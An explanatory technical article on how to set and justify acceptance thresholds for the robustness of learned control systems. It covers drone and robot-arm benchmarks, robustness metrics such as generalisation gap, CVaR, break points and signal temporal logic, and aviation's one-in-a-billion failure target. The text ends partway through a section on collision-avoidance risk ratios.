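# Setting acceptance thresholds for the robustness of learned control systems

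## What an acceptance threshold for a learned controller is

A control system turns sensor readings into commands, as when a thermostat switches a boiler on and off or an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers usually write the rule for doing this by hand. A learned controller gets its rule through training instead. It is most often a neural network whose internal numbers an algorithm has adjusted over a very large number of attempts at the task. Researchers have trained controllers that race drones, spin cars through evasive manoeuvres and move objects with robot arms.

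A learned controller usually performs worse when conditions differ from those it was trained in. Its robustness is how well it performs under the changed conditions. An acceptance threshold, or limit, is the value that a performance measure must reach, under stated conditions and with stated confidence, before the people responsible accept the controller for use.

### Policy, training and trial

Researchers call the rule for choosing actions a policy. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network as the policy for flying a Crazyflie, a miniature drone with four rotors. At every step, the network takes in 17 numbers (the drone's errors in position and orientation, its linear and angular velocity, and the last four commands) and outputs a speed for each of the four motors. It has two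 hidden layers of 64 units each.

The training method was reinforcement learning. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) describes this as a loop in which the controller acts on its surroundings, receives a reward or penalty, learns from it, and acts again. For the Crazyflie, the reward was a weighted sum that favoured staying in the air, closeness to the target, low speed and correct orientation, and penalised abrupt changes of command. Runs ended early when the drone sank below 10 cm or broke other bounds. To get a slower policy suited to inspection work, Lagos Suarez and colleagues sharpened the reward for accuracy, capped roll and pitch at 15 degrees, and cut the permitted speed to a quarter of its baseline. Training took about 6 million time steps, all in a simulator, a program that computes how the drone would move, because a real drone would be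 unlikely to survive the early steps.

The other common route is imitation. An expert performs the task, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions resemble the expert's.

A trial is one run of the controller from a starting state to an end, and the tester scores it as a success or failure or with a number. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which people intend to use the system. It tends to be wider than the nominal conditions, which are the undisturbed conditions the developers trained or tuned the policy for. An unseen environment is one that played no part in training. A perturbation is a deliberate change to what the controller senses, to what its actions do or to the physics it acts on, such as noise on a position signal, a weakened motor or a gust of wind.

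### Why a good training score does not settle acceptance

Training searches for any controller that scores well in the training conditions, so a high score there is mostly evidence that the search worked. The reward may also leave out the harm that matters. For example, the Crazyflie reward has no term for obstacles. That is reasonable in a study of holding position, but it would be a serious gap for a drone that flies beside a bridge.

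Results in simulation may also fail to carry over to real hardware. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers report that a policy optimised purely in simulation performs poorly on real hardware unless the mismatch between the two is reduced. They reduced it by recording real flights, modelling the errors in sensing and motion, and training the policy further in a simulator that included those errors. The vision system still relied on the track looking as it had during training, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

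When a controller learns by imitating an expert, its score can partly reflect the expert's performance. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), an expert supervised a drone policy's training flights and flew part of them. Success under supervision rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third. Without the expert, the policies from this training completed between 11.1% and 21.1% of their test missions, and most of the others ended in crashes. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) found a similar drop in a car controller, from a reported 90.11% success in its training conditions to 18.7% in simulated trials that varied conditions that training had held fixed.

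A poor training score is reason enough to reject a controller, but a good one only makes it worth testing.

### The five parts of a threshold

In this invented example, an operator wants to use a drone with a learned flight controller to photograph bridges and check them for damage. Each mission is one trial, in which the drone follows a planned path along the bridge and returns. The mission fails if the drone strays more than 0.5 m from its path or hits something. The operating domain covers daylight flights at any bridge on the operator's list, in any wind that the operator's manual permits.

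If a controller's maker reports "90% success", the figure has no meaning until the maker also states which event counts as failure, the metric, the test conditions and the confidence.

The first part of a threshold is the event it counts. If the maker counted a mission as successful whenever the drone came home with its photographs, a flight that scraped a girder would pass. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored standard simulated tests of robot arms, adding checks for safety problems such as excessive contact force and the tilting of held objects. The fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs.

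Published definitions of success for drones vary just as much. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a flight succeeds only if the drone reaches its goal without touching an obstacle. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trial succeeds if the drone ends within 0.5 m of the target horizontally and 0.1 m vertically, and the paper measures drift during the trial separately. The inspection drone's limit is also 0.5 m, but it applies throughout the flight. When the definition is loosely worded, even colleagues can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting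 it down. Two of them called the trial a failure and the third called it a success.

The metric is the quantity that the tester computes from the trials. Success per mission looks natural, yet one failed mission in ten means a failure every flight hour if missions last six minutes, and one every five hours if they last thirty. A plain success rate also treats a 0.6 m drift and a collision at full speed alike. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that over-reliance on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. (Measuring the loss of performance across environments and under perturbation takes formulas of its own.)

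A success rate also depends on the test conditions. In *PREM* (2026), one robot policy succeeds in 96.9% of the standard tasks but in 25.7% of the same kind of task under perturbations of position. Conditions can also change unintentionally. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after their laboratory was reorganised, it failed all 8 runs from the same starting arrangements.

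Confidence in a measured success rate depends on the number of trials. The drone policy in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* reached its goal in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three arenas, and these counts alone cannot separate the effect of the arena from luck. If the bridge drone's maker flew ten missions and nine succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from 60% to 98%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty near 90% success at about 19 percentage points either way for 10 trials and 6 points for 100. Acceptance depends on the confidence bound, which is the worst true value still compatible with the results at the stated confidence level. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the bound is 83.2%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey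 adds that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, and correlated trials usually provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

With all five parts filled in, the operator's threshold might read:

- Event: the drone strays more than 0.5 m from its planned path at any moment, or hits something.
- Metric: the share of missions in which this does not happen.
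- Test conditions: bridges absent from training, in a mix of sites and winds that matches the operating domain.
- Limit: at least 90%.
- Confidence: 95%, meaning that a controller with a true success rate below 90% would produce results good enough to pass less than 5% of the time.

If the missions are independent, an exact binomial calculation sets the pass mark at 96 successes in 100 missions. With 90 successes, the observed success rate would equal the limit, but that would not be enough evidence that the controller's true success rate meets it.

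### The problem of arbitrary limits

That threshold is complete, and a tester with a drone and enough bridges could check a controller against it. But it is arbitrary, because nothing supports the 90% or, so far, the 0.5 m. An arbitrary limit could be loose enough to admit a dangerous controller, or strict enough to exclude one that would have flown better than the pilots it was meant to replace.

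The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that it sets no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They fear that standards written for every kind of system at once will leave providers to make arbitrary choices. They propose first asking what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers would fix the event, the metric and the test conditions, but not the size of the limit or the confidence. Tamponi and colleagues hold that the tolerance has to depend on the deployment and be smaller where the risks are greater.

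Engineering guidance can also leave the threshold unspecified. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, which concerns robots and autonomous systems, defines an algorithm as robust if its performance on test data does not "significantly deteriorate" from its performance on training data, but gives no figure for "significantly". A code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does give figures. Its conditions for deployment include a violation rate of at most 1% and an intervention rate of at most 10%. A developer could use these limits for an insulin pump or a warehouse robot, but they would suit both only by coincidence.

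Some measures lack even a rough acceptance threshold. One example is neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates. As of 2021, neither practical experience nor empirical evidence had established how much neuron coverage is sufficient for a specific application. A tester who measures 95% coverage has no way to derive a failure rate from it.

Bragg and Habli sketched a safety argument whose highest claim is that a reinforcement learning system is "acceptably safe", with placeholders for the definitions of "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. They left open whose values should decide what is acceptable, given that people weigh safety, privacy and liberty differently. They also asked whether the benefits of deployment outweigh the safety risks and, if so, "Is this a sufficient threshold?" A drone that saves inspectors from climbing a bridge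 might prevent more injuries than it causes, but people who walk under the bridge could still object because they share the risk and get little of the benefit.

Bragg and Habli also warned that an overly protective reward scheme can defeat the purpose of using a learned system, and that excessive constraints might make the whole system less safe in some conditions. Not every wrong decision is dangerous, so an error rate is not the same as a rate of harm. Much of their argument concerns systems that keep learning in service, and it applies less to a policy frozen before deployment. The question of what is acceptable applies to both, and they left it open.

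### Where a justified limit can come from

An acceptance threshold should at least be traceable to something outside the controller under test. Fan and colleagues require that each threshold come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, and never from the behaviour of the policies they are evaluating. Without such a rule, a maker can look at the results and then choose a threshold that the controller passes. The rule does not guarantee good thresholds. For instance, their 15-degree cap on the tilt of a held object is a rough stand-in for spilling, though a reader can see where it comes from and dispute it. Fan and colleagues also say that their thresholds are not fit for certifying hardware.

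The limit is derived from the safety target, which is the highest rate of harm or failure that people accept for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues explain that testers generally cannot measure risk directly on a learned model, so they have to translate the target into performance that they can measure. According to the same guidance, the criteria for acceptable risk can come from comparison with an existing system, existing standards, the views of experts and users, and lessons from the failures of similar systems. The result is sometimes a single figure. For example, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses domain knowledge to set a minimum mission success rate of 60% for a vehicle.

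The operator of the inspection drone could use three sources of evidence to set the threshold. Records of past flights would show how often drones under human control leave their path or hit a structure, and the learned controller should do at least as well. Experienced pilots and bridge inspectors could say how far a drone may drift before they would take over, which would either support the 0.5 m limit or replace it. Stress tests, which increase the wind or degrade the position signal until the controller fails, would show the margin between those failure conditions and the ones it will fly in.

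## How generalisation and perturbation robustness are measured

Flight records, pilots' opinions and stress tests can support a limit only if they concern the quantity being limited. For a learned controller, that quantity usually compares performance in training or nominal conditions with performance in other conditions. Testers can make this comparison with several metrics, and the choice of metric can change which of two controllers scores better.

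### Unseen environments

Many simulators generate environments randomly. A program for training the hypothetical inspection drone might randomly choose the span of each bridge, the spacing of its piers and the direction of the sunlight. The distribution these values are drawn from is called the training distribution. An unseen bridge can be a new draw from this distribution or one the program never produces, such as a steel truss when every simulated bridge was concrete.

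Testing on new bridges drawn from the training distribution shows whether the controller learned to fly along bridges in general or only along those it trained on. Testing on a truss bridge, a type not included in training, shows how the controller copes with one departure from training, but may reveal little about others. Testers should report the two results separately, because a pooled success rate depends on the proportion of truss bridges in the test.

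Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, made it common in reinforcement learning to test agents on newly drawn environments. Under its standard protocol, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it, an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode and then plays levels from the full distribution. Leading algorithms of the time did significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels in all 16 games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report on a Procgen competition, distinguishes generalising to new levels from coping with a shift to a different domain.

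*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes matching generated game levels to human-designed ones as an open challenge. The drone's simulated bridges could similarly differ from the operator's real ones.

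### Where a perturbation enters

An early benchmark for perturbations was the Real-World RL suite, which researchers at Google released in 2020. It added delays, sensor noise and altered physical constants to standard simulated control tasks. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, cover more than sixty tasks and sort perturbations by whether they affect observation, action or environment. They also distinguish changes to the robot itself from changes in the space around it, which gives four points of entry. For the inspection drone, these might be:

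- Observation: the position signal is 0.3 m off, although the drone is where it should be.
- Action: one motor delivers 10% less thrust than the controller commands.
- Dynamics: a heavier camera makes the drone slower to turn.
- Environment: a gust comes around a pier.

Gu and colleagues also allow noise on the reward. That matters during training, but a policy frozen before deployment no longer receives a reward.

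In tests on a simulated running robot, performance fell quickly as random noise in the robot's sensor readings or actions increased, and it fell faster when the robot had been trained without noise. When a large language model chose the noise for a simulated four-legged robot, noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did more damage than random noise from the same range. Testers therefore have to report whether a perturbation was random or chosen by an adversary, as well as its size.

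Robustness also depends on how long a disturbance lasts. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) disturbed controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. The controllers withstood stronger pushes when the push was brief than when it continued. A false sensor reading that lasted two time steps had no effect on any of them, even at very high values. A statement like "robust to a 0.3 m position error" is therefore incomplete without the error's duration.

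### Eight metrics

In the table, J is the controller's performance, such as the share of missions that succeed, and m is the strength of a perturbation.

| Metric | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | J in training environments − J in unseen environments | percentage points, or the unit of J |
| Retention ratio | J under perturbation ÷ J in nominal conditions | none |
| Ratio of failure rates | (1 − J in changed conditions) ÷ (1 − J in original conditions) | none |
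| Worst case | lowest J over a stated set of perturbations | unit of J |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | mean outcome of the worst few per cent of trials | unit of the outcome |
| Area under the degradation curve | (1 ÷ M) × ∫ J(m) dm, from m = 0 to the strongest tested value M | unit of J |
| Break point | largest m for which J meets the limit at every strength up to m | unit of the perturbation |
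| Recovery time | moment of lasting return to the allowed band − moment of the disturbance | seconds |

### Why a limit on the gap needs a floor

Suppose the bridge operator is choosing between two hypothetical controllers. Controller A succeeds in 98% of missions at its training bridges and 90% at unseen ones. Controller B succeeds in 85% and 84%. If the operator's only limit is a loss of at most 5 percentage points, B passes because it loses 1 point, and A fails because it loses 8. But in 1,000 missions at unseen bridges, A would stray or crash 100 times and B 160 times, so the operator would have bought the less reliable drone.

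The retention ratio has the same problem. On unseen bridges, A keeps 92% of its performance (90 ÷ 98) and B keeps 99% (84 ÷ 85). A's failure rate grows fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while B's rises only from 15% to 16%. All three metrics measure a controller against its own baseline, so a controller that was poor from the start can score well. A manufacturer could even reduce the gap by making the drone perform worse on its training bridges.

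This reversal also occurs in real results. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Moving the objects on the table or adding new ones lowered π0-fast's score from 85.5% to 70.3%, a loss of 15.2 points, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 77.1%, a loss of 20.0 points. Judged by points lost, π0-fast was more robust, but OpenVLA-OFT still scored higher after the changes.

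The ratio of failure rates is useful when success is close to 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99.0% is less than one percentage point, but it means ten times as many failures. The ratio is also unreliable in this range because failures are rare. One extra failure in the original conditions can halve it, and it is undefined if no failures occur there.

A gap limit therefore also needs an absolute floor, such as "at least 90% success at unseen bridges, and at most 5 points lost". B falls below the floor. A still exceeds the gap limit, and it would probably fail the test for the floor too, because a controller with a true success rate of exactly 90% seldom achieves the required 96 successes in 100 missions. The operator would reject both controllers, which is the right decision if 90% is the right floor.

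It is less clear that the gap limit should stay. The people under the bridge are affected by how often the drone fails there, not by its score in a simulator. But a large gap suggests that the controller relies on something peculiar to its training bridges, so its performance might drop even more at the next unfamiliar one. A reasonable compromise is to require the controller to meet the floor, and to investigate any large gap before accepting the controller.

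### Averages, extremes and break points

Suppose that the maker also flies both controllers at their training bridges in increasingly strong added wind, with these invented success rates:

| Added wind (m/s) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 98% | 97% | 94% | 85% | 50% |
| Controller B | 85% | 85% | 84% | 82% | 78% |

The worst case is 50% for A and 78% for B. The area under the curve, with straight lines between the tested points, is 87.5% for A and 83.1% for B. With a limit of 90%, A's break point is 8 m/s, and B has none because it is below the limit even without added wind. B is therefore better in the worst case, and A is better on the other two metrics.

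The worst case depends on which perturbations the tester includes. If the operator's manual ruled out added wind above 8 m/s, A's worst case would be 94% and B's 84%. With a wide enough set, almost any controller's worst case is zero. The metric also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. When there are few trials per condition, the lowest score may be partly due to bad luck.

The area gives every wind speed the same weight, so a speed reached only in a once-a-year storm counts as much as one that occurs in ordinary weather. A tester can correct this by weighting each wind speed by its share of operating time. The area also depends on M, so if the maker stopped testing at 8 m/s, A's area would rise to 96.5%.

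The break point is easier to use because the operator can compare it directly with the winds at the bridges. However, it does not show whether performance declines slowly or collapses beyond that point. It also depends on a limit chosen beforehand, so it cannot be used to justify that limit. Its precision depends on the spacing of the tests, so A's true break point could be anywhere from 8 to just below 12 m/s.

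CVaR is most useful for outcomes that vary by degree. If a controller's five largest drifts in 100 missions were 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6 m, its CVaR at 5% would be their mean, 0.8 m, even if it typically drifted only 0.2 m. Only those five missions determine the figure, so estimating CVaR well takes many trials. CVaR can be useless when missions are scored only as success or failure. A and B both fail in at least 10% of missions at unseen bridges, so the worst 5% of missions are all failures for both, and their CVaR at 5% is the same.

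Recovery time does not measure how far the system strayed. A drone that swings 2 m towards a pier and returns within two seconds has a short recovery time, but it may have hit the pier. Trials in which the drone never recovers have no recovery time, and if the tester leaves them out, a controller that crashes often can have a misleadingly short average.

Average reward can have a similar flaw. At strong disturbances, one of Glossop's controllers scored higher than the others because it failed quickly, which left fewer steps in the average. Reward can also stay level while control gets worse. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) disturbed 21 controllers for one simulated running task in 168 trials, and a monitor that tracked only the reward detected 44.0% of the disturbances. Their own method detected 89.3%, although it used four signals and the reward monitor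 used one.

Some testers measure whether input changes alter the controller's action, not whether the controller succeeds. Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues, in *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters*, call a controller locally robust in a state if no change of up to ε in its inputs changes its output by more than δ. Their metric is the share of sampled states in which this holds. Four of their controllers had nearly equal rewards (131.5 to 132.1) and scored between 98.0% and 99.0% for input changes of 5%, but one was clearly more stable when the changes were larger. The metric does not measure whether the action is good, so a controller that always outputs the same command would score 100%.

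### Requirements over time and tolerance

A success rate does not distinguish a mission that stayed 40 cm inside its limit from one that stayed 1 cm inside. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, allows a finer score. The drone's requirement could be that at every moment t of the mission, its distance d(t) from the planned path is at most 0.5 m. The robustness value of a flight is then

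ρ = the minimum over t of (0.5 − d(t)).

If the largest drift was 0.38 m, ρ is +0.12 m, and if it was 0.6 m, ρ is −0.1 m. A negative value means the flight broke the requirement, and the size of ρ is the distance from the boundary.

More complex requirements follow similar rules. The tester takes the smaller value for two requirements joined by "and", reverses the sign for "not", and takes the highest value within a stated time window for "eventually". An operator could therefore require the drone to return to within 0.2 m of its path within three seconds of a gust, which a simple limit on drift cannot express.

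ρ depends on a single moment, so a flight that touched 0.49 m once gets the same value as one that hovered there for ten minutes. If a requirement covers both position in metres and speed in metres per second, ρ is the smaller of the two numbers, and which one is smaller depends on how the tester scales them.

*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2025) uses this score to define how much change a controller can withstand. The system's parameters have nominal values δ₀, and a deviation changes them to other values δ. The controller tolerates δ if every trajectory that can occur under δ has ρ ≥ 0. Its tolerance is the largest set of deviations for which this holds.

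In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a simulated car has to stay between two boundaries and below a set speed. The parameters are multipliers on its steering and speed commands. At their nominal values, the car meets the requirement, but with other values it swerves across a boundary. Tolerance resembles a break point, but it covers several parameters at once, so it is a region instead of a single number. It is also stricter, since one bad trajectory excludes a deviation. In wind whose gusts have no upper bound, a drone would probably have no tolerance under this definition. Zhang and colleagues note that others could relax the definition so that the requirement only has to hold with a stated probability.

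They consider the full region too hard to compute for a neural network in a random environment, so they search for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement. The smallest they found was 0.256 from the nominal values on a normalised scale in a simulated cart that balances a pole, and 0.020 in a simulated lunar lander. These figures are hard to compare because a normalised distance depends on the scale of each parameter. Each is also only an upper bound on the deviation the controller tolerates in every direction, since a smaller deviation may also break the requirement. For the lunar lander, a simpler search with 10,000 simulations per run found no violation.

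### Gain and phase margins

Control engineers had measures of this kind long before they used neural networks. One is the gain margin, the factor by which the strength of the feedback can increase before the system becomes unstable and its oscillations grow instead of dying out. To calculate it, engineers find the frequency at which a sine wave returns 180 degrees late after travelling once around the control loop. The gain margin is 1 divided by the fraction of the wave's amplitude that remains at that frequency. If half remains, the margin is 2, or about 6 decibels.

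The phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate. Engineers find the frequency at which the wave returns at its original size and subtract its lag there from 180 degrees. With a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) at 10 radians per second, the loop can absorb about 0.08 seconds of extra delay before it becomes unstable. The customary minimum values for both margins are based in large part on engineering judgement.

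These calculations assume a linear loop, in which twice the input produces twice the output. Neural networks are generally nonlinear. A learned flight controller might react almost as strongly to an error of 10 cm as to an error of 1 m, so it has no single gain to multiply. An engineer can approximate the network by a linear controller around one state, such as a steady hover, and calculate margins there, but those margins hold only near that state. The operator also needs more than stability, because a stable drone can still hit a pier on its way back to its path.

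Zhang and colleagues note that comparable measures from control theory require the equations of the system and the controller, while their own method treats both as black boxes. A tester can still apply the idea behind the margins experimentally, by multiplying every command by 1.1, 1.2 and so on, or delaying it by a few more milliseconds each time, until the drone leaves its 0.5 m band. The break point found this way holds for the flights tested, but it lacks the guarantee that a linear calculation provides.

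### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements. They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings, and ran 50 trials per task.

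Under some of these changes, success rates fell from above 90% to 0%. When the researchers moved the objects, OpenVLA and pi0 scored 0% on one group of tasks, and the third policy, pi0.5, scored 38%. As they gradually increased the displacement, success rates collapsed beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and pi0 and at roughly 0.4 for pi0.5. These displacements resemble break points, although a user would have to convert the simulator's units into centimetres before comparing them with distances on a real table.

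Fei and colleagues built a larger benchmark on the same tasks, with 10,030 variants and seven types of perturbation. In the first round of tests, their success rates included these:

| Policy | Unperturbed | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
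| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

UniVLA is the best of these three when the arm starts in a different pose and by far the worst when the camera moves. Averaging the seven columns would hide this difference. Fei and colleagues describe the changes that caused the steepest drops as modest, but these include moving the camera back to as much as twice its original distance. That would be extreme for a robot bolted beside its own table, but plausible for one that people set up again each morning.

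The policies lost little performance when the instruction was reworded, largely because they ignored it. Fei and colleagues replaced the instruction with an empty one, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object as the target, success fell almost to zero because the policies still tended to reach for the original object. A high retention ratio is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the tester has also checked that the controller changes its behaviour when it should.

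Perturbations also did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT through 2,000 trials for each single perturbation and each pair, leaving out the rewording, and calculated covariances from the success rates. The covariances were consistently negative. In terms of retention ratios, a negative covariance means that the ratio under both perturbations is lower than the product of the two separate ratios. If wind and a poor position signal each left the inspection drone with 90% of its performance when acting alone, the product would be 81%, but the drone might do worse than that when both occur.

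Training on perturbed examples helps, but it changes what the test measures. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 such examples, and its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Because the training included moved cameras, this result no longer measures how the model performs under an unfamiliar kind of change. Its success rate with a different starting pose was still only 30.3%.

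Later policies have done much better. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.2% of the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. When the arm's starting pose changes, it succeeds in 96.2%. Overall, the perturbations lower its success rate by 10.4 points, so it keeps 89% of its original success rate but fails nearly seven times as often.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus, with one trial for each of 1,506 tasks. Its policies all attempt the same tasks, which allows a direct comparison. With a moved camera, one new policy succeeded in 71 tasks that its baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded in 9 that the new policy failed. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs LIBERO-PRO with 20 trials per task, whereas Zhou and colleagues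 ran 50, and averages four types of perturbation with equal weight. A policy that scored 100% on three types and 0% on the fourth would average 75%, which could mislead a user who encounters the fourth type every day.

### Measuring loss and recovery on a power grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies several of these metrics to a learned controller that advises electricity grid operators on actions, such as switching connections, to keep power lines from overloading. The researchers tested the controller on a small simulated grid in 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. They changed only the measurements the controller received, not the grid itself.

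Three programs made the changes. The first made random changes that imitated faulty or missing measurements. The second adjusted all the measurements slightly at every step to make the controller's best action look less attractive. The third used reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack. The researchers capped the small adjustments at 10% because earlier work had found that the grid's own data checks miss errors up to that size. The cap therefore has a basis independent of the controller under test, unlike most perturbation sizes in robot benchmarks.

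To measure robustness, Tjhay and colleagues subtracted the total reward with perturbations from the total without them. They also counted the steps in which the controller chose a different action and the steps it survived before the grid failed. The controller kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time under the small adjustments and in most tests with random errors, but less than 30% of each under the learned attack. Random errors changed between 6 and 34 actions per 1,000 steps, depending on how often the errors occurred, and the learned attack changed 53. Random errors also made the controller take more actions to earn the same reward, so the total reward did not reflect the extra actions.

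To assess recovery, the researchers measured degradation time, from the start of the perturbation to the lowest reward, and restoration time, from that low to the highest later reward. In one stretch under the small adjustments, degradation lasted about 190 steps and restoration about 110 steps (roughly nine hours). The highest later reward can still be below normal, so they also reported how far the reward fell and how far it came back.

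The recovery figures would have been misleading on their own. The learned attack was by far the most damaging, yet it had the shortest average degradation time (424 steps) and the fewest degradations per 1,000 steps, probably because a grid that has already failed cannot degrade or recover any further. The area between the two reward curves was no more reliable as a ranking. Per 1,000 steps, it was 146 when a new random error had a 40% chance of appearing at each step, but only 78 when one appeared at every step.

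Tjhay and colleagues set no thresholds for these metrics. They leave that to future work with the people who would decide whether such a system is safe to operate.

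## Records of past operation: limits from historical failure rates

When a learned controller takes over work that people or older machines already do, their failure rate is an obvious starting point for its safety target. French law applies this idea to railways, where a new technical system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a principle known as "globally at least equivalent". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) discusses this principle and describes average human performance as a promising benchmark for many systems with learned parts.

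A target of this kind covers the whole system, for example as accidents per million hours. Someone still has to work out how much of the permitted risk to allot to the controller, and how much of that share to allot to unfamiliar or disturbed conditions. Since the certification of Concorde, civil aviation regulators have divided such a target among the failures of an aircraft's systems.

### One in a billion per flight hour

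Rule 25.1309, which covers the equipment and systems of airliners certified in the United States, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule, puts "extremely improbable" at an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

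According to the FAA, British regulators derived this figure in three steps:

- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system failures together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- The regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

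The accident rate came from experience and the 10% was a rough estimate, but the regulators had no such basis for the figure of 100 conditions. They introduced it because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. An older European version of the guidance, the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, states that the number is assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause three times as many severe accidents as the target allows.

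The JAA also explains that it started from the record because it seemed reasonable not to allow new designs a higher rate of serious accidents from their systems than earlier aircraft had. This is a value judgement and does not follow from the record.

Less severe conditions may occur more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
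| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | about 10⁻⁹ |

The operator of the inspection drone could also set limits by severity, with a stricter one for collisions than for straying from the path.

The FAA warns against using the numbers alone. No single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The agency also says the values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with the accompanying fail-safe rules, have continued to be acceptably safe in service. This record supports 10⁻⁹ better than the original derivation does, but a drone maker who borrowed the number without the rules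 could not claim the same support.

The JAA considers its methods not directly applicable to software, because it is not feasible to assess the number and kind of errors left in a finished program. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aviation guidelines therefore set no failure probability for conventional software and require a more rigorous development process where an error would do more harm. He expects regulators to require both a failure probability and a rigorous development process for learned components.

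### Risk ratios in collision avoidance

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system detects other aircraft and tells the pilot, or the drone's autopilot, how to avoid them. Engineers judge it by how much of the existing risk it removes:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

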